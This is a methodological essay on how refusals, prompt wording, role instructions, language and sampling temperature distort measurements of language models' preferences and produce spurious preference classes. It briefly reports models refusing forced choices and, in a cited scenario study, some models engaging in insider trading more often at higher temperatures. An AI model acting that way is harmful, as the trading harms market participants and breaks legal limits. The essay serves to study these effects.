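Refusal rates can differ greatly between settings, even for the same model and questions. In the direct requests for *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Opus 4.8 refused to choose in 74 of 720 answers (10.3%). It objected that a single letter would distort a judgement that depends on the situation, or that the decision was not its to make. The other three Claude models never refused in this condition, and Opus never refused when the researchers used the subscriber program. In a later run, Opus refused in 85 of 720 answers without a system prompt and never with a generic one. When the questions were in English, Opus refused 5.1% of the time, Fable 5 refused 0.6% of the time, and the six other models never refused.

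Refusals can also cluster in one question. Through the subscriber program, 26 of Haiku's 39 answers to a dilemma about pleasure and discipline were unusable, out of 40 unusable answers in total. On the other 17 dilemmas, 2% of its answers were unusable.

The researchers nearly missed these refusals because, when an answer did not simply give a letter, their program looked for an A or a B anywhere in the text. Haiku had written sentences such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B", and the program recorded a letter each time. A program that takes the first letter it finds will read this sentence as "A" in both orders. This made Haiku appear locked on the dilemma about pleasure and discipline when it was refusing to choose.

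The researchers corrected this by counting an answer only if it begins with A or B. Taken literally, even this rule would count an English refusal that begins "Both options have merit" as a vote for B. A different reading error gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an index of 0.11, which would have made it look almost indifferent. Its index was 0.80 after they collected the answers again. They found these errors because they kept the full text of every answer.

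Reading a model's scores directly can hide refusals too. Researchers usually rescale the probabilities of the allowed answers to add up to 1, and the result looks like any other choice rate, however much probability was left out. Ren and colleagues did this and checked the amount left out. It was typically below 2%, but for one model it reached 82% on at least one prompt. Some of that probability may have belonged to refusals and some to harmless openings such as "The user would".

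### Dropping refusals can reverse a preference

Many researchers drop refusals and calculate choice rates from the remaining answers. This is harmless if the model refuses equally often whichever option it would have chosen. Suppose instead that a model would choose A 60 times and B 40 times, but refuses half the times it would have chosen A. That leaves 30 answers for A and 40 for B, so A's share falls from 60% to 43%, and the model appears to prefer B.

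The effect on the utilities is simple to calculate. If the model refuses in a share r of the cases in which it would have chosen an item, dropping those refusals changes the item's utility to

u + ln(1 − r)

When r is 0.5, the utility falls by 0.69. Every comparison that involves the item changes by the same amount, so the remaining answers still fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and it is impossible to tell from them that some are missing.

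Suppose a model refuses to choose under one wording of the question but not another. Its underlying preferences are to choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 69%. Under a neutral wording it never refuses, and its ranking is A, B, C. Under a blunter wording it refuses half the time when it would have chosen A. It then chooses A over B in 43% of the remaining answers, B over C in 60% and A over C in 53%, so the ranking becomes B, A, C. If the researcher pools the two wordings, the data really do come from two Bradley-Terry classes with different rankings, but the classes differ only in what the model is willing to write.

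Refusals can also upset the balance between the two orders. Suppose that a model always picks the first option, and a researcher asks about A and B 20 times in each order. Without refusals, the model picks each option 20 times. If it refuses ten times when A comes first and never when B comes first, it picks A 10 times and B 20 times, so it appears to prefer B even though it ignores the options. The researcher can avoid this by calculating the choice rate in each order, excluding refusals, and then averaging the two rates.

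A researcher can also calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. With 55 answers for A, 35 for B and 10 refusals, A's share would be between 55% and 65% if the model had always chosen, so A stays ahead either way. On the dilemma about pleasure and discipline, 26 of Haiku's 39 answers are missing, so the range of possible shares covers two thirds of the scale.

### When refusals become a class of their own

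Some researchers may prefer to keep refusals and code them as a third answer. A mixture model can then produce a "refuser" class, which declines almost every question, alongside a class that makes choices.

If the model refuses 10% of the time on every pair, a refuser class with 10% of the weight fits the data perfectly. So does a single class with one ranking and a 10% chance of refusing. The two descriptions can't be distinguished using data from independent calls. The two-class description has an effective component count of 1.38, which would overstate the number of orderings because only one of the classes has any preferences.

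A refusal rate that varies between questions can produce more classes. Haiku refused or gave an unusable answer 5.6% of the time overall. A refuser class with this weight would predict about two such answers on the dilemma about pleasure and discipline, but there were 26. A mixture model can fit them only by adding a class that refuses this dilemma in particular. That class would reflect Haiku's reaction to one topic rather than how it ranks the values. If the researcher had pooled Opus's answers from the subscriber program and from direct requests, a refuser class would mainly have separated the two sources.

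### What a coin-flip term can absorb

Chawla and colleagues discarded every answer that named neither letter, so the coin-flip term in their formula covers indecision only when the model still answered with a letter.

The mixture's coin-flip term describes some of this behaviour exactly. Suppose a model answers "B" in 20% of calls regardless of the options, and follows its utilities in the rest. If each pair appears equally often in both orders, these "B" answers add 10 percentage points to each option's share of choices, just as coin flips in 20% of calls would. A coin-flip share of 0.2 therefore accounts for all of them, and the mixture needs no extra component. The term fails when the indecision depends on which options the model is comparing.

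| What happens | Effect on the pooled choice rates | Can a coin-flip share absorb it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks at random in a fixed share of answers | Every rate moves towards 50% in the same proportion | Yes |
| The model repeats one letter in a fixed share of answers, with both orders equally common | Every rate moves towards 50% in the same proportion | Yes |
| The model picks at random or repeats a letter only on pairs it cannot rank | Only those pairs move to 50% | No |
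| The model refuses more often when it would choose a certain item, and the researcher drops the refusals | That item's utility falls | No |
| The model refuses on certain pairs, and a program misreads the refusals as letters | Only those pairs move towards 50%, if both orders are equally common | No |

In the car example, a coin-flip term makes the fit worse. It could bring the car's rates closer to 50%, but it would also lower the rate at which $3,000 beats $2,500, which should be 100%. Each component applies a single coin-flip share to all its pairs, so it cannot predict 50% for pairs with the car and 100% for pairs of cash amounts. Two components that rank the car in opposite ways can imitate this pattern. Because an unranked item affects every pair that includes it, the imitation would also predict unseen pairs better, which may explain some of the mixture's success in the Vermont study.

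## When is a class only a way of wording the question?

Researchers often ask a question in several wordings so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrasing. If the wordings lead to different rankings, the pooled answers can look the same as answers from a model with several preference orderings.

### Three wordings make a cycle

Suppose a model comparing three job offers always follows the same order when the question is worded the same way. When a researcher asks which offer it prefers, it follows the order A, B, C. When asked which offer is more appealing, it follows B, C, A, and when asked which one it would go with, it follows C, A, B. The researcher uses each wording equally often. The table shows how often the model makes each choice.

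| Choice | "Prefer" | "More appealing" | "Go with" | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| C over A | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In the pooled answers, every pair splits two to one and the preferences form a cycle, although no single wording produced one. The best single Bradley-Terry class gives the three offers equal utility and predicts 50% for every pair. Three noise-free orderings with equal shares fit perfectly, with an effective component count of 3. No other mixture of noise-free orderings fits, because the rates are exactly at the limit set by the triangle inequality (0.67 + 0.67 − 0.33 = 1) and only these three orderings reach it, so the mixture recovers the ordering each wording produced from the pooled totals alone.

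This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with wordings in place of voters. Chawla and colleagues trace the idea back to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. The arithmetic is the same whether the voters are outlooks inside the model or sentences the researcher wrote. A researcher who recorded the wording of each question can tell the two cases apart. If the model drew one of the three orderings at random for each answer, the rate for every choice in the table would be 0.67 under each wording, instead of 1 or 0.

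### Fifty ways to ask for a preference

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how much real paraphrases change a model's choices. They had a language model paraphrase "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 versions. The items were 200 numbers below 1,000, 200 common American first names and 199 invented city names. They arranged each set in a random ring and paired every item with its two neighbours. With about 200 pairs, two orders and 50 wordings, each model made about 20,000 comparisons per set.

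Some preferences were strong on average across the wordings. The larger number won 70% to 79% of the time, depending on the model, and primes beat other numbers 60% to 73% of the time. Names more common among babies born in 2020 won 65% to 75% of their comparisons, while names more common in 1960 won 34% to 42%. Names that start with a vowel won 60% to 76%. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name listed 82% of the time.

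Because such features overlap, the researchers also fitted a regression to estimate each one's effect separately. They checked it on minimal pairs, which differ in one feature and match as closely as possible on the rest. The predicted and actual win rates correlated at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names. The correction can be large. Multiples of ten won only 37% to 52% of their comparisons in the main data, but the feature raised the win rate by 31% to 35% from a baseline of 50% in the minimal pairs. A researcher who names a class after its top-ranked items can therefore easily pick the wrong feature.

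Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices differed between wordings by more than chance in all 21 combinations of feature and item set that the researchers plotted. The most extreme wording was "which one would you put first?" Under it, Gemini overwhelmingly chose the name or city that comes first in the alphabet, or the smaller number, though across all wordings it chose the larger number 70% of the time. In an older data set that covered every pair of numbers, only 0.2% of the choices under this wording conflicted with a single ranking, compared with a third under "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" The most consistent ranking of numbers in the study was therefore a sorting order, which shows that a class can be highly consistent without being a preference.

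"Please identify your preferred option" was also an occasional outlier, for no obvious reason. Commands tended to bias choices toward the first option listed, and questions with an inserted phrase, such as "Which name, from the pair, gets your vote?", may have biased them toward the second. Part of the effect of wording is therefore a change in position bias.

A wording's effects also tended to carry over from one set of items to another. If it led models to favour the first name listed, it was likely to lead them to favour the first city too. A class's reappearance with new items is therefore weaker evidence that it reflects a real outlook, because a class created by a wording will also reappear if the researcher reuses that wording.

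In an appendix, Blumer and colleagues used a mixed-effects model to divide the variation in the results into parts due to the wording, the pair, and everything else. Wording accounted for 1% to 20%, and the pair for 3% to 42%. A separate test found more variation between wordings than chance would produce in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and item set, and both exceptions involved Gemini 3 Flash. But the percentages do not measure how far the wordings disagree about the ranking, because the analysis has one term for each wording and one for each pair, and so treats a wording's effect as the same shift for every pair. If one wording favours Emma over Olivia and another favours Olivia over Emma, the difference goes into the remainder, along with random noise.

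The number of wordings also matters. If one of 50 wordings makes the model sort alphabetically, its class has 2% of the weight and barely changes the effective component count. If one of only four does, in a design like Chawla and colleagues', its class has 25% of the weight and raises the count from 1 to 1.75.

### Edits, frames and contexts

Small edits to the text usually affect a model's answer less than changes in perspective or procedure. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged who, if anyone, was at fault. The researchers then changed the posts or the procedure and counted how often the verdict changed.

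| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three runs not unanimous) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Trivial detail added, changed or removed | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Story retold from another point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21.0% | 13.0% | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| Same instructions moved to the system prompt | 39.0% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 21.0% |

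GPT-4.1's verdicts changed after trivial edits at almost twice the noise rate, so Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's conclusion that the effect of such edits is within the noise does not hold for that model. The noise rate is also high, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to differ from the usual verdict. Retelling the story clearly had a larger effect, and tended to move blame from one person to everyone or no one. However, the retellings removed the forum's own vocabulary as well as changing the point of view.

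*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) compares the effect of paraphrasing a question with the effect of changing the task. Five models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes", either with no stated purpose or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests (37%). Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 (10%), which is not clearly more than the 5% expected by chance.

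These results are compatible with those of Blumer and colleagues. Their 50 wordings included some that arguably ask a different question, and they tested for changes in particular features, such as alphabetical order. Their items also gave the models little reason to prefer one over another, so the wording could more easily change the choice.

In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to choices between 50 outcomes, such as receiving money or saving lives. The rankings in different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, so classes formed by context would rank most outcomes similarly but differ on some sensitive comparisons. Under the school-essay prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions under the video-script prompt and for none in the other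 three contexts.

Describing the same facts as gains or losses can have a much larger effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), all six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording when they had no additional information. Llama 4 Maverick chose it 84% of the time under the gain wording and 5% under the loss wording. Pooling the two wordings equally gives 45%, which looks like near-indifference. A mixture model fitted to many such pairs could find a cautious class and a daring one. More information almost eliminated the gap for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-4o-mini.

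Forced choice may exaggerate the effects of wording. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models could answer "uncertain" as well as yes or no. Switching from gain to loss wording changed the answer in 32% of cases but reversed it between yes and no in only 0.63%. Most changes were from yes to uncertain or from uncertain to no. The tasks differed from those in the six-model study, so the comparison is only suggestive.

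### Role instructions ask for another standpoint

A paraphrase is supposed to leave the question unchanged, but a role instruction changes it. A researcher who tells a model to answer as a comedian wants to know what a comedian would find funny, so if the ranking changes, the model may only be following the instruction.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose which of two tasks to carry out and fitted utilities to its choices. When they told the model to play an evil character, the new utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with its usual ones. Pooling the choices from both conditions would produce at least two reproducible classes with very different rankings, but one of them would result from the researcher's instruction to play a role.

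The Vermont study's prompts varied the model's role as well as the wording. Half of the joke prompts cast the model as a professional comedian, yet Chawla and colleagues describe all four versions as having the same meaning. GPT-OSS 20B's effective component count of 2.00 on jokes could therefore reflect two equal classes, one with the preferences the model shows as a comedian and the other with its usual preferences. But three unequal classes or the two presentation orders can also produce a count of 2.00.

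Even an irrelevant introduction can change the answers, so *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* compares prompts that give the model a set of values with prompts that give it a neutral persona, instead of with prompts that have no introduction. A comedian prompt needs a similar comparison, perhaps with a role unrelated to humour.

### The same question in another language

Translating a question can change a model's choices, even when the translation is meant to preserve the meaning. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages to choose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger amount later. Both models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future without a special verb form. Earlier studies had found the same difference among human speakers. This suggests that the models' choices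 reflected a real difference between groups of people, though both models are long out of date.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgements varied between six languages but had little connection with native speakers' values. Concern for others, which psychologists often regard as widely shared, did not significantly predict the models' decisions in any of the six languages. A preference class that appears only in Hindi prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned Hindi speakers' values.

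According to *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), most comparisons fail to separate the language of the question from the language in which the model reasons. If a model reads and reasons in German, either the reading or the reasoning could be responsible for a preference class that appears in German. To separate them, a researcher would have to ask in German and have the model reason in English, then ask in English and have it reason in German.

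### An artifact or a preference that depends on context?

A class that appears only under certain wordings can be read as an artifact. The options stay the same, so a chooser that cares about the options has no reason to change its ranking when the researcher writes "select" instead of "determine". The number of possible wordings is also unlimited, so a researcher could keep finding new classes by rewording the question.

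On the other reading, the preference itself depends on context. People reasonably choose different words for a news article and for a post to friends, and a model may rank the same options differently for different readers. Trhlik and colleagues favour this reading and argue that a prompt with no stated purpose is also a context. When the prompt stated no purpose, all five models leaned more towards richer countries than they did on average across contexts. If there is no neutral wording, we can't dismiss the other rankings as departures from the true one. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted.

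The argument for context dependence is strong for roles and tasks, which give the model new information about what the answer is for. The argument is weak for close paraphrases and for gain and loss wordings, which add no such information. "Which one would you put first?" falls in between, because it can mean either "which do you like best?" or "which comes first in order?"

A model's internal activity can also provide evidence. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's activity that predicts its usual preferences between tasks. Along this direction, harmful tasks scored 4.5 points lower than harmless ones under the usual prompt, but 1.2 points higher when the model played the evil character. The difference did not change sign in a similar measure based on a separate program that only represents the text. Pushing the activity along the same direction also changed which task the model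 chose in all six roles. This is good evidence that a role changes how the model values the options, as well as what it writes. Researchers could take the same measurement for paraphrases. If Gemma's choice between two names changed when it was asked which to "put first", but the names' scores stayed the same, the model would be sorting the names without valuing them differently.

### What data would tell them apart

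Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, worked out which choices are possible if framing acts only through utility. In their theory, a frame is something like a "best-seller" label, which can raise but not lower the utility of the product that carries it. People differ in their utilities and in how much a label affects them, but each picks the product with the highest utility.

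Even this flexible theory rules out some plausible data. Suppose 70% of people choose product a when nothing has a label, 45% choose it when only b or only c has one, and 10% choose it when both do. Everyone who chooses a despite a label on b would also choose it with no labels, and the same is true for c. Both groups of 45% therefore fall within the 70%, so at least 45 + 45 − 70 = 20% of people belong to both. These people rank a above both labelled rivals and would still choose it when both have labels, so no population of this kind could produce the 10% figure.

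These frames apply to individual options, whereas a wording applies to the whole question. If every wording can have its own utilities, the theory can fit any consistent ranking under each wording, including alphabetical order, so a good fit would not be evidence of a preference. To test the idea, a researcher has to limit how a wording can change the utilities.

One way to tell whether a class reflects the context or only the wording is to write several paraphrases of each context and ask about the same pairs in all of them. If the preference depends on the context, the ranking should stay the same across paraphrases of a request for a news article and change when the task becomes a video script. It should also hold for wordings that the researcher left out of the fit. If the ranking changes as much between two news prompts as between a news prompt and a script prompt, it depends on the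 wording. For Llama, the 10% and 37% found by Trhlik and colleagues are evidence that the preference depends on context, but they do not show whether the ranking in each context survives paraphrasing.

Wording can also frame a single option. In the simplest version of Cheung and Masatlioglu's model, a label multiplies the option's weight by a fixed amount. With pairs of options, the label therefore adds the same amount to the option's utility gap over every rival. If marking A as "recommended" raises its share against B from 50% to 73%, a gain of 1 in utility, it should raise A's share against C from 73% to 88%. If the label raises A's share against B but lowers it against C, a change in A's utility can't explain the result.

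### Inconsistency within one wording

Pooling wordings can't explain choices that are inconsistent within a single wording. The Vermont study found excess intransitivity under every combination of prompt and order that it tested, so different wordings can't be the whole cause. Wasson and colleagues used only one wording, and most of their sets of choice rates still did not fit any mixture of orderings.

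The results of Blumer and colleagues support the same conclusion. In their older data, which covered every pair of names, 10% to 28% of the choices under a single wording conflicted with the best ranking for that wording, excluding one wording that led to alphabetical sorting. When they took a majority vote across all 50 wordings, only 7% conflicted. Pooling therefore made these choices more consistent, whereas it made the choices among the three job offers less consistent. The wordings seem to produce largely the same ranking of names, while their noise and position bias differ and partly cancel out. For numbers, the vote left 17% in conflict, which suggests that the wordings disagreed more. A majority vote can also hide a few wordings that produce different rankings.

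A model that reasons before answering could frame the question differently each time, even under a fixed prompt, but that can't explain the results for every model in the Vermont study. Gemma 3 12B answers without a separate reasoning stage, yet its Moral Machine choices were among the most intransitive in the study, even with wording and order fixed.

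## Can temperature and uneven noise look like different preferences?

Answers that follow the same ranking can end up in separate classes if some are more random than others, because a class's utilities determine both its ranking and how closely its choices follow that ranking.

### Temperature divides the utility gap

Writing s for a token's score and T for the temperature, the full softmax formula is

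P(token i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. If the answer is a single letter, the chance of "A" among the answers that name one of the two letters is

P(A) = σ((s_A − s_B)/T)

so the temperature divides the gap between the two scores. Buchanan and Foster show that this is equivalent to adding random noise to each score and choosing the highest total, with T setting the size of the noise. If A leads by 2, it wins 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 73% at 2. Temperature never changes which letter is the favourite.

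The formula holds only if the program draws from the whole vocabulary. Many programs have a setting called top-p that discards unlikely tokens before the draw. With a top-p of 0.9, the program keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds 90%, so a letter with a 95% probability comes up every time.

Suppose a researcher pools two equal sets of answers, one collected at a temperature of 0.5 and the other at 2. Option A's utility is 2 higher than B's, and B's is 2 higher than C's.

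| Gap | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Pooled | One Bradley-Terry class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (A over B, B over C) | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 (A over C) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A single Bradley-Terry class that matches the pooled rate of 86% for A over B predicts 97% for A over C, but the pooled rate for A over C is 94%. Two classes of equal size fit both rates exactly. The utility gaps for A over B, B over C and A over C are 4, 4 and 8 in the sharp class, and 1, 1 and 2 in the flat class. The effective component count is 2, although both classes rank the items A, B, C. A researcher can recognise this case by comparing the utility gaps, which are all four times as large in the sharp class.

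Mixed noise levels make choices between distant items less one-sided than a Bradley-Terry model predicts, while a constant position bias makes them more one-sided. If both are present, the two effects can partly cancel, so a good fit with one class doesn't rule out either.

The coin-flip term in the Vermont mixture accounts for some of this effect. A coin-flip share of about 9% would match both pooled rates in the table. But that share keeps every rate below about 95%, while items with a gap of 8 would have a pooled rate of 99%, so a second class still improves the fit if the utilities cover a wide range.

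Mixed temperatures can't explain the intransitivity in that study. At each temperature, the probability of choosing the higher-scored option rises with the score gap, so the average across temperatures rises too, and strong stochastic transitivity still holds. Chawla and colleagues also kept each model at one temperature. But even at a fixed temperature, a prompt can make answers sharper or flatter by widening or narrowing all the score gaps. Models followed a ranking much more consistently under some of the 50 wordings that Blumer and colleagues compared than under others. Pooling such wordings can produce a sharp class and a flat one even when the temperature setting stays the same.

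### Noise and taste in studies of people

Economists who model consumer choice call the inverse of the noise level "scale", and have long known that it is easy to confuse with taste. In a logit model, the importance of price to a shopper always appears multiplied by the shopper's scale, so a careful shopper who cares a little about price can produce the same data as an erratic one who cares a lot. *Confound it! That pesky little scale constant messes up our convenient assumptions* (Louviere and Eagle, 2006) is a conference paper on this problem. Extreme response style, the habit of choosing the ends of a rating scale, creates a similar confusion in surveys.

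Ratios of weights are safer, because the scale cancels. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve language models to choose between investments and estimated each model's scale and its risk aversion, which is a ratio. Risk aversion differed less than fourfold between models, but scale differed almost fortyfold, even though every model's temperature was 1. If one investment is better by 2 units of utility, Gemma 4 31B would choose it 95% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 52%, ignoring any position bias. A mixture model fitted to the pooled answers of such models could easily separate them by noise and miss the differences in their risk aversion.

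Confusion between scale and taste also affects the number of classes. Magidson (2018) told a conference that standard statistics for choosing the number of classes often favour too many to interpret, and listed the confusion of preference with scale as a further difficulty. His remedy builds on the scale-adjusted latent class model, which Davis, Burton and Kragt trace to a 2007 paper by Magidson and Vermunt. In a simple version for pairwise choices, each answer belongs to a preference class k, which sets the utilities, and a scale class s, which sets a multiplier λ:

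P(A over B) = σ(λₛ × (uₖ(A) − uₖ(B)))

This model can fit the pooled temperatures above with one preference class and two multipliers, one four times the other. With 50 items, one ranking and two noise levels take 51 free parameters, compared with 99 for two separate Bradley-Terry classes. If the smaller model predicts new choices equally well, there is little reason to think that the second class has different preferences.

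Related models let the scale vary continuously. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* combines differences in taste with a scale that moves all of a person's weights up or down together. However, Davis and colleagues relay a warning that even a model with both may not be able to tell them apart. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, show that the estimates are hard to interpret because a flexible model of taste already lets all the weights rise and fall together, so it includes differences in scale whether or not the researcher adds a separate term for them.

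*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) separates what a model values from how precisely it acts on those values. The models played three games that set private gain against the good of the group. The researchers estimated the weight each model gave to its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment, along with its decision precision, tendency to repeat itself and lapse rate. This joint estimate predicted held-out choices better than one that assumed optimal planning. The researchers used a single utility function for each set of choices, so the study does not show how many preference classes would remain after correcting for imperfect decision-making.

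### What happens when researchers change the temperature

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, varied the temperature directly. His models played a two-player game in which each player chooses one of two actions. One player gains if the actions match, and the other gains if they differ. The 216 versions of the prompt varied the player's role, the prizes, the letters and the order. The table gives results for three models that answered without reasoning, at the lowest and highest temperatures he kept.

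| Model | Temperature | Answers giving a prompt's less common action | Prompts with at least 95% the same action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.25 to 1.25 | 9.3% to 31.4% | 122 to 2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.25 to 1 | 18.4% to 36.1% | 75 to 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.25 to 1.5 | 1.5% to 6.9% | 201 to 152 |

All three models became more random at higher temperatures, as the formula requires, but the same temperature produced very different amounts of noise in each. A model needs a score gap of at least 4.4 to give the same letter 95% of the time at a temperature of 1.5, and Gemma 4 met this standard on most prompts. High temperatures also spoil answers. About 15% of Qwen3.8's replies at 1.5 were unusable, and Foster dropped that setting.

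Temperature changes rankings much less than choice rates. Trhlik and colleagues repeated their comparison of countries with Llama 3.3 70B at five temperatures from 0 to 0.8. The rankings had an average correlation of at least 0.976 with those at temperature 1, and countries moved by about half a place or less on average. Differences between contexts were significant in 25 to 31 of 60 tests at the lower temperatures, compared with 22 at temperature 1, perhaps because less noise made the same differences easier to detect. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, found no significant difference in any of eleven models between temperature 0 and the developer's recommended setting. These results do not rule out a sharp class and a flat class with the same ranking.

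Temperature can matter much more when an answer involves more than choosing between two letters. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) used a scenario to test whether models would engage in insider trading, with 300 runs at each temperature. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature, but violations by a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model increased roughly tenfold as the temperature rose. The largest change for a single model was 48 percentage points, whereas repeated runs at a fixed temperature differed by 3 to 10 points. Part of such an increase can occur without any change in preference, because a higher temperature makes any unlikely response more common. For example, a response with a gap of −3 has a probability of 0.2% at a temperature of 0.5 and 5% at a temperature of 1.

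In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o almost always expressed indecision at a temperature of 2, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B showed no significant change. If a researcher pooled GPT-4o's answers across temperatures and kept the undecided ones, a mixture model could find an undecided class made up largely of answers from the highest temperature.

Asking a model to choose at random doesn't produce clean noise either. Foster told models to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other otherwise. When the probability was one half, the letter named in that instruction received 67% of Qwen3.8's immediate answers, 75% of Gemma 4's and 81% of Nemotron's. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 immediate answers. So when a model writes that it is picking at random, its choice in a single prompt may be far from the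 fair coin flip that the Vermont mixture assumes, though its choices can average out to 50/50 if the researcher varies the letters and the order.

### At temperature zero, only prompts can differ

At a temperature of zero, each prompt has essentially one fixed answer, so repeating the prompt adds no information. With four wordings and two orders, each pair of items has eight answers, so its pooled choice rate must be a multiple of one eighth. Any preference class found in such data can only be a group of prompts.

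A model's choices can be nearly deterministic even at temperatures above zero. When the prizes gave Gemma 4 no reason to favour either action, it chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies in one of the two roles, despite reasoning at a temperature of 1. The pooled share for each action was 50% only because Foster listed each one first equally often. When one action had larger prizes, Gemma 4 chose that action in all 40 replies to 65 of the 72 prompts. A class found at a temperature above zero therefore doesn't necessarily reflect random variation within a prompt.

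### An early step in the reasoning can settle the answer

If a model answers with one letter and no reasoning, the only random event in the call is the draw of that letter, so there is no earlier event for a class to correspond to. A model that reasons first makes hundreds of draws before it answers, and one of the early ones may decide the outcome. If an early phrase such as "the law should decide" settles which principle the model then follows, the two-step draw in the mixture model literally describes what happens, and each class corresponds to a real event within the call.

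When a model reasons before answering, temperature affects more than the sharpness of its choices. Sun and Zhang point out that it influences the text from the first token onwards, and so the probabilities at the moment of choice. This can reverse a preference. Suppose a model has three possible opening words. One has a probability of 40% and always leads to A, while the other two have 30% each and always lead to B. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses B 60% of the time. At 0.25, the most likely opening gains probability and the model chooses A 61% of the time. At zero, it always chooses A. A researcher who pooled a reasoning model's answers across temperatures could therefore find classes with different rankings, which is impossible with one-letter answers to a single prompt.

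Foster's transcripts may contain an example of such events. In the role that gains from a mismatch, Gemma 4 chose Left in about 15% of its replies once the prizes were unequal. Foster read five replies that chose Left and five that chose Right. In all ten, the model correctly worked out the mix of choices that an opponent could not exploit. In the replies that chose Right, it then predicted that the opponent would go for the large prize. In those that chose Left, it concluded that both actions would earn the same and broke the tie by looking at the players' combined earnings. Twenty replies from Claude Haiku 5.5 showed a similar split. For these models, choice rates varied little between versions of the prompt, so the difference probably arose during the reasoning.

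Even so, these replies are weak evidence of two preference orderings. The reasons may justify a choice the model was already likely to make, and both arguments concern a single game. To count as an ordering, a line of reasoning would have to produce the same ranking over many other pairs.

Reasoning also tends to reduce variation. When told to choose with unequal probabilities, Nemotron gave the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers but in only 46 after reasoning. In *GYROval*, models made the same choice with and without reasoning on 90% to 97% of questions. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) sampled ten long answers at a temperature of 0.9, inferred a ranking of values from each, and measured how well the rankings agreed. Agreement was higher after alignment training, and higher for everyday dilemmas than for questions about public issues. However, average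 agreement can't show whether the ten answers fall into two distinct groups or differ gradually.

### One ranking with uneven noise

Temperature affects every comparison in the same way. Noise can also be specific to particular items, for example when a model's size estimates are precise for most cities but uncertain for one. This kind of noise can cause violations of strong stochastic transitivity.

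Suppose that each time the model compares two items, it draws a utility for each from a bell curve and picks the higher one. A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Their standard deviations are 3, 0.1 and 0.1, so only A is very uncertain. The chance that one item beats another is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, μ is an item's average utility, and σₓ and σᵧ are the standard deviations. A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C almost every time, and A beats C 75% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as B does, so the deficit is 0.25, even though the average utilities give one clear ranking.

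A mixture fits these rates perfectly. The order is A, B, C in 63% of draws, B, A, C in 12%, and B, C, A in 25%, which gives an effective component count of 2.4. Every draw of the three utilities produces some ordering, so a ranking with uneven noise is always formally a mixture of orderings and always passes the triangle inequality. The mixture would also predict unseen pairs well, because A's noise affects every pair that includes A. A researcher might still attribute a quarter of the answers to an outlook that puts A last, when they only reflect noise in the model's utility for A.

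Mazeika and colleagues fitted the formula above, with a separate average and variance for each outcome. Chawla and colleagues describe that model as if the noise were the same for every item, and they make the same assumption in their transitivity test. Their conclusion that no single ordering can explain the choices therefore does not apply to the main model they argue against. For 50 items, that model has 98 free parameters, fewer than half as many as their five-component mixture. Fitting it to the Vermont data and comparing its predictions for held-out pairs with the mixture's would be a fairer test than comparing the mixture with either of the single-utility models they used.

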